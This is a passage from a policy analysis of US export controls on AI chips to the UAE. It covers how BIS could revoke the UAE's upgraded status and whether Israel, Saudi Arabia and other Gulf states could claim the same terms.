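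Warren describes the UAE as one of the countries of concern in the GAIN AI Act. But if the final text defined those countries by Country Group, the UAE's move out of D:4 could take it off the list. American companies with data centres in Abu Dhabi would have a strong interest in that definition.

None of the bills is designed to give the Defense and Energy Departments a formal role in the UAE procedure. A new House majority could propose one that does, but Trump could veto it. Democrats had won 258 of the 435 House seats with four races undecided, according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of the Senate and, if every member voted, 290 votes in the House. For the next two years, the House majority will probably have more influence through investigations and spending bills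 than through new export laws.

### Taking the status away

BIS can withdraw the UAE's status as quickly as it granted it. The same exemption that let BIS change the regulations in July without public comment would let it remove G42 from the list or return the whole country to D:4. BIS has not published any grounds for removal or promised to review the approvals regularly.

Washington has previously withdrawn trusted status from companies with a lot to lose. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end validated end user status for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that had invested billions of dollars there. It gave them 120 days' notice and later replaced the status with annual approvals. The companies' large investments did not protect their status, but they helped persuade Washington not to cut the factories off completely.

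Withdrawing the UAE's status would be harder. American companies are due to receive about four-fifths of the country's chips, so moving the UAE back to D:4 could hurt Microsoft and OpenAI as much as G42, unless BIS kept their exemption. The UAE could also respond by reducing investment or military cooperation, and American troops use its Al Dhafra Air Base. An administration would probably need strong evidence of a serious breach before it took that risk, and it now has fewer licence records to search for that evidence.

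Limited action against one company is more likely. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, so officials with doubts could let it lapse. The approvals for the armed forces and the American companies have no expiry date, and BIS would have to end them by a public decision. Setting an expiry date for every approval, perhaps after two or three years, would make it easier to withdraw trust without a diplomatic crisis.

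Losing the status would stop new deliveries but would not bring back the chips already in Abu Dhabi. According to Just Security, the July decision may be vulnerable if regional relationships shift or power changes hands in Washington. If the reported 500,000 chips a year arrive, approved bodies could have received more than a million by the time a new president takes office in January 2029.

### Other states' claims to the same terms

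Other governments have no legal right to the UAE's terms. BIS decides on each country separately and has never published a test that a government could show it had passed. These governments have a stronger political case for the same terms, because the UAE made the same kind of argument when it pointed to India's treatment.

Unlike India, the UAE belongs to none of the four main export control regimes, and Warren says it has not sought to join them. Its promotion makes it difficult for BIS to refuse another friendly state for being outside the regimes. Warren asked Lutnick whether BIS planned to promote more such countries.

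Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms, and doubts that favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia can last. Israel has the strongest claim based on the war because it fought Iran alongside the United States. Moving from Country Group A:6 to A:5 would do little for its access to AI chips, because A:6 membership already exempts it from the destination requirement, but the move would give Israel much wider use of STA.

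Saudi Arabia would gain more. It can point to the $1 trillion of investment it has promised, its status as a Major Non-NATO Ally and Humain's record under export licences. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region and has signed both Pax Silica declarations. Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and has suffered repeated Iranian attacks. Some of the reasons BIS gave for the UAE apply to each of these countries, but none has a published agreement to match chip purchases dollar for dollar with investment in the United States.

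BIS could use the UAE's list as a model without moving another country to A:5. It could leave Saudi Arabia in D:4, for example, and exempt only American cloud companies and a few Saudi bodies with proven controls. Amazon could then supply its Riyadh data centre as easily as its sites in the UAE, while Humain would still need licences until BIS had enough evidence to trust it.
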